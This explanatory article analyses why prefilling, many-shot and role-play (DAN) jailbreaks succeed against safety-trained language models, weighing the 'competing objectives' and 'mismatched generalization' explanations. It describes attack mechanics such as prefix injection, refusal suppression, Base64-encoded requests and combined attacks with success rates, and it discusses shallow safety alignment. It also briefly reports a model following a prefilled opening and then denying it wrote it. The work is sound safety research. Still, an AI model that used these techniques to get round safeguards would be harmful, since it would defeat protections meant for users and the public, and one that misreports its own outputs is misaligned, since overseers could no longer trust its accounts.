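# Why prefilling, many-shot and role-play jailbreaks work: competing objectives, gaps in safety training, or both

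## What are the three attacks, and what are the two explanations for them?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. People have swapped jailbreaks for chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude online since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Three well-known kinds look very different. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with many examples of harmful questions and compliant answers. A role-play attack tells the model to play a character who has no rules. The most famous is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now".

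Most discussion of why such attacks work starts from two explanations that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken*. The first is that other things the model learned, such as continuing text and following instructions, outweigh its training to refuse. The second is that its training to refuse did not cover the kind of input the attacker sends. The two are hard to tell apart, largely because of how developers build chatbots.

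### From text predictor to chatbot

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size with further training, answered in two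 sentences and stopped.

That further training begins with instruction training. The developer shows the model questions paired with good answers and has it predict the next token as before, but only the answer's tokens count toward the score. Learning from preferences usually follows. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and reinforcement learning then shifts the chat model toward answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training is whatever part of this work, by examples or by reward, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and it need not be a separate stage. It uses far less text, and far less varied text, than pretraining.

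During a chat, the model receives the conversation as one long sequence of tokens. Software called the chat template joins the messages and surrounds each one with special tokens that mark its role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. After the latest user message, the template adds the tokens that open an assistant turn. The model generates from this assistant-start position until it produces the token that closes the turn. It has no separate record of which earlier assistant words it generated, so words that someone else writes into an assistant turn look the same as the model's own.

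So it matters who can write in which part of the conversation. Users can write anything in the user turns. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, point out that companies hide the system prompt and tightly restrict the assistant's region, while anyone who runs a model on their own machine can insert any token anywhere.

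### What counts as a success

Wei and colleagues sorted the answers by hand into refusals, on-topic answers to the harmful request, and unclear cases, such as instructions for a bath bomb in reply to a question about bombs. They did not grade the on-topic answers for accuracy. Most later work reports an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes several ways to calculate it. Some researchers average over repeated attempts at each request, and others count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. An attack that works one time in ten on every request scores 10% by the first method and about 88% by the second, if each request gets twenty independent attempts.

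Another model nearly always decides which answers count as harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier built for the job caught 97% of the harmful answers but also flagged some harmless ones. Three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, caught between 6% and 65%. These were small open models with an untuned prompt, so the figures are weak evidence about how a frontier model would do in the same role. But the choice of judge can change conclusions in other studies too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a case in which one attack's success rate, measured with a rule-based judge, was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reverses the order of the two models. Comparisons within one study, under one judge,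 are therefore more reliable than comparisons across studies.

Some experiments avoid the judge by measuring the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They usually report this as a negative log-likelihood (the negative logarithm of that probability), so a lower number means the harmful answer is more likely. This measure detects changes long before the model produces a harmful answer.

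### The three attacks

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to explain how to fold a paper boat. Asked directly, the model apologises and declines.

To prefill, the attacker sends the same plain request and also writes the start of the assistant's turn, with a few words of agreement and perhaps a title for the folding instructions. The model generates only what comes after. The attacker doesn't disguise the request or change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), but does need to control the answer's first tokens. Anyone running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, has that control. With a hosted model, it depends on the company's programming interface, or API. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for developers, recommended prefilling for ordinary purposes, such as forcing an answer into a set data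 format or keeping Claude in character in a story. Anthropic's current API reference still describes the feature, but some models no longer support it and return an error if a request ends with a partly written answer.

The attack still works on open-weight models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports harmful output from a wide range of recent models, none of which was fully robust. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average success rate of 49.6% on five somewhat older open models before a new defence was added.

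A many-shot attack puts many example exchanges, called "shots", before the real request and leaves the answer to the model. For *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues had a model with no harmlessness training write hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and put the real request at the end. In the paper-boat case, the model would receive a long transcript in which an assistant explains how to fold hats, cranes and frogs, followed by the question about the boat. The attack relies on in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to their weights. People often use the same ability harmlessly, for instance when they show a model a few translated sentences before asking for another.

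This attack needs a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Context windows grew from around 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million over the course of 2023, and hundreds of examples did not fit before then. In its basic form, the attack also needs an API that accepts an invented dialogue history, since consumer apps such as ChatGPT did not let users insert one. This requirement is less strict than it seems, because the attack still worked when Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated the dialogue, or used "Question" and "Answer" as labels.

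Role-play needs only an ordinary message. The attacker describes a character, or persona, who is free of the model's usual restrictions, gives detailed instructions for playing it, often asks for the character's name at the start of each reply, and then asks how this character would fold a paper boat. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts of many sorts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. Much of that length is instructions, and a single prompt often combines several tricks.

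### The two explanations

Wei and colleagues call their first explanation competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals are usually compatible. But an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, so that the model must either give the forbidden answer or produce a response that pretraining and instruction training both heavily penalize.

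Wei and colleagues' main example is prefix injection, in which the user asks the model, in an ordinary message, to begin its answer with a cheerful, harmless-looking phrase. They think two pressures act in turn. First, the model writes the opening because the request for it is harmless and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. Then its pretraining favours continuing with an answer over refusing, because in ordinary text people who have just agreed to something seldom decline it in the next sentence. In the spring of 2023, prefix injection got on-topic answers from GPT-4 on 22% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 3% when the researchers sent the requests unaltered. It got none from Claude v1.3.

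They also gave a reason to expect the conflict to persist in larger models. They say GPT-4 was based on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training objective combines a reward for good answers, a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before this training, and a term for predicting pretraining text. Safety is therefore traded off against text prediction even during safety training, and using more data or a larger model doesn't remove that tradeoff.

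The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more text than safety training, so the model acquires abilities that nobody anticipated when writing the safety data. When a request uses one of those abilities, the model can understand and answer it, but its training to refuse doesn't carry over.

A clear case is Base64, a standard code that rewrites any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests in Base64 and asked for answers in the same code. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%. The researchers reasoned that large models see enough Base64 in pretraining to read it, while safety training probably contained no requests in that form. They could only infer what safety training lacked, because neither company had published its safety data. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, mostly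 failed to understand the encoded text, and 91% of its results were labelled unclear, so the weakness appeared along with the ability to read Base64.

In small open models, too, the attack depends on the model's ability to decode the request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) left Llama-3.1-8B out of its tests because the model could not decode Base64 at all. On two larger Qwen2.5 models, roughly a fifth of encoded requests drew a response above the study's threshold for harm. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), Mistral 7B responded to an encoded request for ransomware with a claim to have decoded it, followed by the opening of *Hamlet*. Encoded requests normally come inside a template that explains the code, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that comparing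 them with plain requests therefore attributes the template's effects to the code.

### Where the three attacks fit

Researchers still sort jailbreaks by these two explanations, often with the same two examples, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). Prefilling, many-shot and role-play attacks are hard to sort this way. Peláez-González and colleagues classify prefilling as mismatched generalization, and many-shot attacks and DAN as competing objectives. But prefilling is like prefix injection, the standard example of competing objectives, except that the attacker writes the agreeable opening instead of asking the model for it. Their own explanation of prefilling is that a model that would refuse at the outset tends to complete a harmful answer once it has begun, which describes the model's tendency to continue text at least as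 much as a gap in its safety training data.

Both explanations also fit the other two attacks. Many-shot prompts exploit in-context learning, a strong and useful tendency, but a transcript with hundreds of harmful exchanges is also unusual in safety data. Anil and colleagues found that relabelled and translated dialogues seemed to work better than the standard layout, and suggested that these were less like what safety training had covered. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that even random filler text could get past a model's safety training. Filler contains no harmful pattern to copy, so in-context learning is unlikely to be the full explanation. Wei and colleagues put DAN under competing objectives because it relies on instruction following and on a fixed opening for each reply, yet Claude v1.3,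 which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, refused every role-play attack they tried.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart partly because they overlap. How strongly a model tends to refuse an input depends on whether its safety training covered similar inputs, so better coverage and a stronger tendency to refuse can be the same change. *INSEP* (2026), a recent defence, includes training a model to refuse after agreeable openings drawn at random from a pool of 86. If the model then resists prefilling, one could say either that the training filled a gap or that refusal now outweighs continuation, and the drop in attack success would look the same in both cases.

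## What evidence would tell the two explanations apart?

To separate the two explanations, researchers need experiments in which each predicts a different result. Four kinds come close:

| What the researcher does | Prediction if other objectives outweigh refusal | Prediction if safety training did not reach the input |
|---|---|---|
| Increases the pressure to answer, but keeps the input familiar | More harmful answers | Little change |
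| Adds safety training on the attacked kind of input | The attack gets harder, but works again under more pressure | The attack stops working on that kind of input |
| Looks for signs of harm in the model's internal states | The model registers the harm and answers anyway | The signs are weak or missing |
| Compares larger models | The weakness persists at every size | The weakness grows if abilities outrun the safety data, and shrinks if the data keep up |

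The difficulty is that each experiment tends to change something else at the same time.

### Changing the pressure

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested two pairs of prompts on GPT-4. Prefix injection, which tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, worked on 22% of their 32 harmful requests, but on only 6% when they replaced the phrase with "Hello!". Refusal suppression, which gives the model rules forbidding apologies, disclaimers and the words that refusals usually contain, worked on 25%. When they inverted the rules to encourage apologies, GPT-4 answered none of the requests. The two prompts in each pair have nearly the same layout, so an odd layout can't be the whole reason the attacks work. Their success also depends on what the instructions push the model to write, as competing objectives predicts.

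These percentages come from only 32 requests, so a difference of seven answers to two could happen by chance, although eight to none rarely would. The unaltered requests are a better control than the inverted rules, which push the model toward refusing. GPT-4 answered 3% of the unaltered requests, which supports the same conclusion.

Keeping the input equally familiar is harder. Safety data probably contain fewer prompts that ask for a gleeful opening, like the agreeable phrase, than prompts that ask for a greeting, so switching to "Hello!" reduces the pressure but also makes the prompt more ordinary. Because the safety data were secret, Wei and colleagues described their evidence as "indirect confirmation". A better experiment would use a model with public safety data and raise the pressure in steps, on prompts that resemble those data throughout. In many-shot attacks, a researcher can raise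 the pressure by adding examples one at a time, but each example also makes the prompt longer and less like ordinary safety data. Role-play prompts usually combine several devices, which a researcher would have to test separately.

### Adding the missing examples

If an attack works because of a gap in safety training, filling the gap should stop it. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, which comes close to testing this. Role-play attacks almost always failed on that model, although Wei and colleagues report a 9% success rate for one prompt that combined role-play with a scripted line partway through the answer. But the model also refused a harmless question about a mythical creature when it came inside the same role-play prompts, so it had not simply learned to spot harmful requests behind a character. At least one of the study's other attacks also worked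 for each of the 32 harmful requests.

This fits mismatched generalization well, because the training fixed the vulnerability only for the kind of input it covered. But it doesn't exclude competing objectives. If a model refuses nearly everything in a certain format, its tendency to refuse there may be strong enough to outweigh the instruction to play along.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more controlled attempt. The attack gives the model a text that breaks off where the natural continuation is harmful. The researchers trained Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to refuse abruptly on three kinds of incomplete prompt. The model then became more vulnerable to most of the other kinds, which suggests that it had learned to recognise surface patterns in its training examples. The training also helped more on complete prompts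 than on incomplete ones, even though all the new examples were incomplete. The paper attributes this to a conflict between refusing abruptly and continuing a text coherently. The experiment therefore gives evidence for both explanations, since the failure to carry over to other kinds of prompt looks like a gap in safety training, and the weaker effect on incomplete prompts looks like a result of competing objectives.

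Safety training sometimes helps against attacks it never included. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studies models that become less safe when trained to reason about harmless problems. A small amount of further safety training, using only plain harmful requests, made prefilling and requests rewritten in the past tense substantially less successful, though both attacks still worked often. The benefit was weaker on WildJailbreak, a dataset that covers nearly 5,000 jailbreak tactics. Training on plain requests may generalize further than its examples would suggest, or it may have strengthened refusal everywhere, by enough to defeat some attacks but not others.

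To test whether an attack depends on a gap in safety training, a researcher could train one copy of a model on extra refusals of prompts that use the attack, and another copy on the same number of extra refusals of plain requests. If only the matched examples helped, the attack probably depended on a gap. If both sets helped about equally, the overall strength of refusal would be the better explanation. Partial success would still be hard to interpret, because the attack may exploit a conflict between objectives that no set of examples can remove, or the model may just have needed more examples.

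### Looking inside the model

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that casts doubt on using a model's recognition of harm to tell the two explanations apart. The reasoning is that if a model recognises a request as harmful and answers anyway, another objective seems to have overridden safety, whereas if the model takes the request to be harmless, its safety training seems to have missed that kind of input. The researchers tested a small model with attacks they had designed to match Wei and colleagues' two explanations, so they knew the intended cause of each attack.

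Jain and colleagues trained a model on an artificial language in which every input combines tasks with material to perform them on. Whether an input is safe depends on the combination, as in ordinary requests, where "design" is harmless with "cycle" but harmful with "bomb". Safety training taught the model to output a blank symbol for unsafe combinations. To imitate competing objectives, the researchers wrote inputs that mixed safe and unsafe elements, giving the model a legitimate instruction to follow alongside the harmful one. To imitate mismatched generalization, they used task symbols that had the same meaning as familiar ones but never appeared in the safety training.

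They then averaged the model's internal states over safe inputs and over unsafe inputs, layer by layer, and measured which average each attack's internal states were closer to. Safety training had pushed the two groups apart, as it had in chat versions of Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3. It did this by making small weight changes that acted mostly on unsafe inputs. Successful attacks of both designs produced internal states close to those of safe inputs, and the weight changes barely affected them.

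So a missing sign of harm doesn't establish a gap in safety training's coverage, since the attacks designed as competing objectives produced the same result. But those attacks may not have isolated competing objectives. By the researchers' definitions, the two tasks in a safety-training input were either both safe or both unsafe, so an input that mixed them was also new to the model. If so, the effects of competing objectives are hard to separate from those of novelty, even in a language that researchers invented for the purpose.

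Clear evidence that a model represents a request as harmful wouldn't settle the question either. Models learn a lot about dangerous subjects in pretraining, so a model could represent a request as harmful even if its safety training never connected that representation to refusal for this kind of input. If the model answered for that reason, the cause would still be a gap in safety training.

### Comparing larger models

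Wei and colleagues expected the conflict between objectives to persist in larger models, and they argued that scale alone wouldn't close the gaps in safety training either. A larger model acquires more abilities, and safety training may not extend to them. Their example was ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in ROT13, but they expected that a later model might, and safety training would then have to work on those instructions too.

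Their own comparison of two models gave mixed results. Three popular role-play prompts got harmful answers to between 78% and 97% of requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 50% to 75% from GPT-4. Base64 prompts got harmful answers to 3% of requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read the encoding, and 34% from GPT-4. But the models differed in more than size. GPT-4 had apparently also had more effective safety training, since OpenAI reported that it answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

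A later study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), supports the idea that models' limited ability makes some attacks less effective. It scored answers by how useful they would be to someone with harmful aims. Many attacks that used ciphers or less common languages scored lower than the models' refusal rates would suggest, probably because the models wrote worse answers in them. The paper warns that such attacks could become more dangerous as models get better at using these ciphers and languages.

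Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating the effects of size and safety training in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They tested models from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam, against attacks that add a few disruptive tokens to the end of the input. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. When the task was judging film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time on the smallest model in the open Pythia family and less than 20% of the time on the largest. On the spam task, however, one fifty-fold increase in size made the attack more successful. Safety-trained Qwen2.5 models, tested on harmful requests, became steadily more robust with size. The researchers think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example, just as larger classifiers learned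 more from each example of the attack when trained on them.

In these experiments, size mainly made safety training more effective. They did not test prefilling, many-shot or role-play attacks, so the result may not fully apply to those. But it weakens the last prediction in the table. A larger model may become more robust because its safety training reached more kinds of input, or because the same examples produced a stronger tendency to refuse.

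For attacks that resemble human persuasion and role-play, the trend looks better for defenders. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. In most of the methods, the attacker saw the target's answer and tried again. More capable attackers did better, and success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on a general knowledge test. But the targets had received different amounts of safety training, and because companies don't publish how much they spend on it, Panfilov and colleagues used the target's general ability as a stand-in for its defences. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their ability predicted, and later Llama releases lost that advantage, so safety training evidently affects robustness separately from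 ability.

Tests of deployed systems suggest the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of request, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, attributed such gains mainly to developers' effort and investment, and secondarily to more capable models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, ran the same tests on the safeguards of four leading models. Breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Companies can put filters around a model as well as train it to refuse, so these comparisons don't measure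 safety training alone.

Jailbreaks still sometimes work on even the newest models. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, which they probably aren't, an attacker with a 1.4% chance each time would have about even odds of succeeding within 50 tries.

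Wei and colleagues were right that scale alone does not prevent jailbreaks. Their worry that larger models might have ever more weaknesses to defend is harder to judge. The best-defended models now take much more effort to break, but developers also put far more work into defending them. A weakness that persists at every size fits both explanations, since it could come from a lasting conflict between the model's objectives or from safety data that never cover all of its capabilities.

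### What a combined attack can show

The most successful attacks in *Jailbroken* combined several techniques. One used prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64, so both explanations could apply to it. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 56% of the 32 requests under this attack, and Claude v1.3 to 66%. Adding restrictions on writing style raised these figures to 69% and 84%. Adding a request for website-style content as well brought them to 94% and 81%. With this last combination, GPT-4 also answered 93% of 317 further requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks, and Claude answered 87%.

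Such results show that defences against single tricks are not enough, but they are much weaker evidence about why the mixture works. Perhaps Base64 hides the request from the model's safety training and the other two parts add little. Perhaps each part works on different requests, so the mixture covers more of them. Or the whole prompt may be so unlike the safety data that its strangeness matters more than any one part. Three parts can be present or absent in eight combinations, and Wei and colleagues tested five: no attack, each part alone, and all three together. Without results for the three pairs, we can't tell which parts depend on each other.

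Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, found that combining known techniques made attacks on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b much more successful. They took this as support for mismatched generalization, reasoning that safety training had not covered the combinations. But they also suggested that the combined tasks leave the model with too little capacity to judge safety, which would be a kind of competition. Their data don't distinguish the two explanations.

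A complete experiment would vary pressure and familiarity separately. Here is one with invented numbers, showing the share of harmful requests that a model answers:

| | Familiar form | Unfamiliar form |
|---|---|---|
| No added pressure | 2% | 10% |
| Added pressure | 10% | 38% |

Each change alone adds 8 percentage points. If the effects just added up, the two changes together would give 18%, but the actual figure is more than twice that. This might mean that pressure and unfamiliarity strengthen each other.

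The same numbers can also be expressed as odds, meaning harmful answers divided by all other outcomes. A rate of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so each change alone multiplies the odds by about 5.4. Applying both multiplies them by about 30, which gives odds of roughly 0.6 to 1, or 38%. On this scale the two changes act independently, and their separate effects account for the whole result. Statisticians call any effect beyond the separate ones an interaction, and whether this table contains one depends on whether the reader adds percentages or multiplies odds.

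Wei and colleagues' Base64 tests form a table of this kind, though both factors concern encoding. GPT-4 answered 3% of the plain requests, 9% when only the request was in Base64, 6% when only the answer had to be, and 34% when both were. That 34% is higher than predicted either by adding the separate effects (about 12%) or by multiplying the odds (about 18%). The mixture of Base64, prefix injection and refusal suppression fell below both predictions. GPT-4 answered 56% of those requests, compared with 75% predicted by adding the separate effects of the three parts and 98% by multiplying the odds. All these predictions are rough because they depend on the rate for plain requests, and GPT-4 answered only one of those.

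The Base64 figures also complicate the standard example of mismatched generalization, because the form of the answer matters as well as the encoding of the request. Wei and colleagues suggest that whether the model refuses depends partly on the opening words of its answer, and that encoding the answer makes those words harder for it to read. Prefix injection exploits the same dependence on opening words.

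### Three meanings of "mixed cause"

Saying that both explanations are right can mean at least three things.

Both causes may contribute. In the invented table, either pressure or unfamiliarity alone raises the success rate from 2% to 10%, and the two together raise it to 38%.

Alternatively, both causes may be necessary. This would be the case if pressure alone and unfamiliarity alone had each left the rate at 2%, and only the combination had reached 38%. Fixing either problem would then stop the attack, so this case is more hopeful for a developer. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) calls jailbreak robustness "a multi-mechanism safety problem", which leaves open whether the mechanisms contribute separately or depend on one another.

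It is also possible that there is only one failure and two ways of describing it. A simple model makes this easier to see. Let A stand for the pull toward answering a particular input and R for the pull toward refusing it, and suppose that

log(odds of a harmful answer) = A − R.

Pressure raises A. If the strength of refusal, R, depends on how well safety training covered similar inputs, then R is roughly w × c, where w is the overall weight that training gave to refusal and c is the coverage for this input. An unfamiliar form lowers c and therefore R. The model answers when A is larger than R, which can be described as other objectives outweighing safety or as safety training failing to cover the input. Both descriptions are true, and neither is the one real cause, because the outcome depends on both A and R.

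This model also produces the invented table. Each change adds about 1.7 to A − R, which multiplies the odds by 5.4. A 38% success rate can therefore occur without any special interaction between pressure and coverage.

Experiments can still measure a difference between the two explanations. Raising c for one kind of input should increase the pressure an attacker needs there and have little effect elsewhere. Raising w should help against every kind of input that safety training has reached at all. Neither change guarantees that the attack will fail, because a large enough A can exceed any fixed R. Many-shot attacks behave somewhat like this, since safety training delays them but doesn't stop them. If enough safety training examples made the model certain to refuse under any pressure, this simple model would be wrong, and a gap in coverage would be the better description.

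### Sorting attacks by training data

In 2025, Peláez-González and colleagues tried to make the original scheme more precise by defining each weakness in terms of the data a model learned from. They picture the pretraining text as a large region containing two smaller, overlapping regions that preference training covers, one for helpful responses and one for harmful ones. Competing objectives occur in the overlap, where a response is both helpful and harmful, so training both encourages and discourages it. Mismatched generalization occurs in the parts of the large region that preference training did not cover.

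They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, which occurs where examples in the harmful region are too sparse to protect against small changes to the input. The typical attack on this weakness adds a string of tokens chosen by an optimization algorithm. A fourth category contains attacks that combine several weaknesses, including the mixtures in *Jailbroken*.

They also divide mismatched generalization by whether it occurs in the input, as with ciphers and rare languages, or in the output. Prefilling belongs to the output group because the attacker changes what happens once the answer has begun, even though safety training may well have covered the request. Within competing objectives, they class many-shot attacks as a use of in-context learning, and DAN as a human-written prompt that adds a second goal to the forbidden request.

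The division between input and output is useful because it separates an unfamiliar request from a familiar request with an unfamiliar answer. But the definitions exclude some possibilities that experiments need to test. They place an input in the overlap only if preference training covered it, so a single technique can't involve both competing objectives and a coverage gap. A DAN prompt that safety training had never touched would fall outside the overlap and count as mismatched generalization. The right category for a DAN prompt therefore depends on the training data, which Peláez-González and colleagues did not examine.

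Some attacks seem to be grouped by what the attacker controls. The output group also includes attacks that change only the sampling settings, which determine how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. The prompt in these attacks contains nothing unfamiliar. The attacker makes the program pick less likely tokens more often, and some of those tokens begin an answer instead of a refusal.

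## Why does a model continue an answer it would have refused to begin?

A safety-trained model can be almost certain to refuse a request but unlikely to refuse once an answer is under way. Prefilling exploits this by starting the answer for the model. Ordinary safety tests, in which researchers send a request and read the reply, measure only whether the model refuses at the start.

### What prefilling changes

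In the paper-boat example, the model receives a half-finished answer that opens with a few words of agreement, and it assigns probabilities to the next token.

Write x for everything before the answer, and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the answer's tokens. If the attacker fixes the first k tokens, the model produces a particular remainder with probability

P(yₖ₊₁, …, yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₖ) = P(yₖ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₖ) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

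where the vertical bar means "given". How likely the model was to write the first k tokens itself appears nowhere in this formula.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening its answer with those words of agreement, and a 60% chance of giving the folding instructions once it has. When asked directly, it gives the instructions by this route 6 times in 100,000. If an attacker prefills the opening, it gives them 60% of the time, although its weights and the request are the same.

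In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical extreme case in which training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the rest of the answer certain once that token is in place. The complete answer would then have probability zero, so the model would look perfectly safe in ordinary tests, but prefilling that one token would be enough to get the answer.

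Prefix injection tries to reach the same position by instructing the model to begin its answer with a given opening, so it succeeds only if the model obeys and then goes on to answer. The success rate alone doesn't show which step failed. The odd instruction may also affect how the model continues. Prefilling skips the first step and leaves the request unchanged, so it comes much closer to isolating the model's tendency to continue what it has begun. In a chat model it can't isolate that tendency completely, because instruction training also favours finishing an answer that the user asked for.

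A prefilled opening also affects a model somewhat differently from one it generated. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct its own answers to 20 prompts and other models' answers to the same prompts. It predicted the next token more confidently in its own answers, while its base model showed almost no difference. So although the template doesn't record who wrote an assistant turn, a large chat model can partly tell from the wording. That doesn't always help it resist. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, prefilled openings that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual answers to harmless questions of taste. In 28% of cases, the model followed the opening but, when asked, said it had not written it.

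### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Qi and colleagues use the term shallow safety alignment for safety training that changes mainly the first few tokens of the answer. Their evidence comes from the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, open models from 2023 and early 2024.

The chat models' refusals nearly always began with the same few words. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

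Qi and colleagues then prefilled the openings of refusals in the base models, which had no safety training. Without a prefill, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. That rate fell to 16.4% after "I cannot", 5.4% after "I cannot fulfill" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". The last of these lowered the rate for Gemma's base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who say they can't help seldom go on to help, so a base model has already learned how to continue a refusal. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to begin with a refusal.

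To see whether training takes this shortcut, the researchers compared each chat model's next-token predictions with its base model's. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position it is

KL = sum over all tokens v of P_chat(v) × log(P_chat(v) / P_base(v)),

with both probabilities conditioned on the same request and the same preceding tokens. It is zero when the models make identical predictions. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, one starting a refusal and one starting an answer. If the chat model gives the refusal token 98% and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is about 2.8. If the two models give a later token 60% and 55%, it is about 0.005.

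Qi and colleagues calculated the divergence along harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At the tenth token, for instance, they compared how the two models would continue after nine tokens of a harmful answer, as the models would have to do after a nine-token prefill. In both model families, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a similar but less extreme pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones.

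The attack's results fit this pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave a harmful answer when asked directly. With five tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, it gave one 42.1% of the time. Ten tokens raised this to 51.5%, twenty to 56.1% and forty to 57.0%. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens. The rate levelled off well below 100%, so prefilling did not always make the model continue.

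Shallow alignment also helps explain some attacks that don't prefill anything, including those that change only the sampling settings. Some attackers use an optimization algorithm to find a string that jailbreaks the model when added to the end of a prompt. They usually have the algorithm maximize only the probability of an agreeable opening, because the rest of the answer tends to follow.

A model can also continue a harmful answer that is inserted after a refusal has begun. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) cut off refusals at random points and inserted a short piece of a harmful answer, using a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had trained further on ordinary refusals. With 25 inserted tokens, the model continued harmfully 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% when the harmful tokens came at the start, so having already begun to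 refuse gave it no measurable protection. The model's tendency to continue seems to depend mostly on the latest words, even when they contradict everything before them.

### Why training leaves the later tokens alone

In supervised safety training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns from the first token of each refusal how to respond to the request, and from every later token how to continue a refusal that has begun. The examples don't include answers that start to help and then refuse, because people have no reason to write them. Qi and colleagues constructed some for an experiment and noted that the text isn't coherent.

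Reinforcement learning could fill this gap in principle, because it scores answers that the model samples, including any that start badly. But a model that usually refuses seldom samples such answers. If 99.9% of its answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, at most 100 out of 100,000 sampled answers have a bad opening from which it could learn to recover. If the model recovers in 5% of those, there are at most five recoveries to reinforce. The rest receive low scores, which make the bad openings less likely as well as what follows them, so the model then has even fewer chances to learn recovery.

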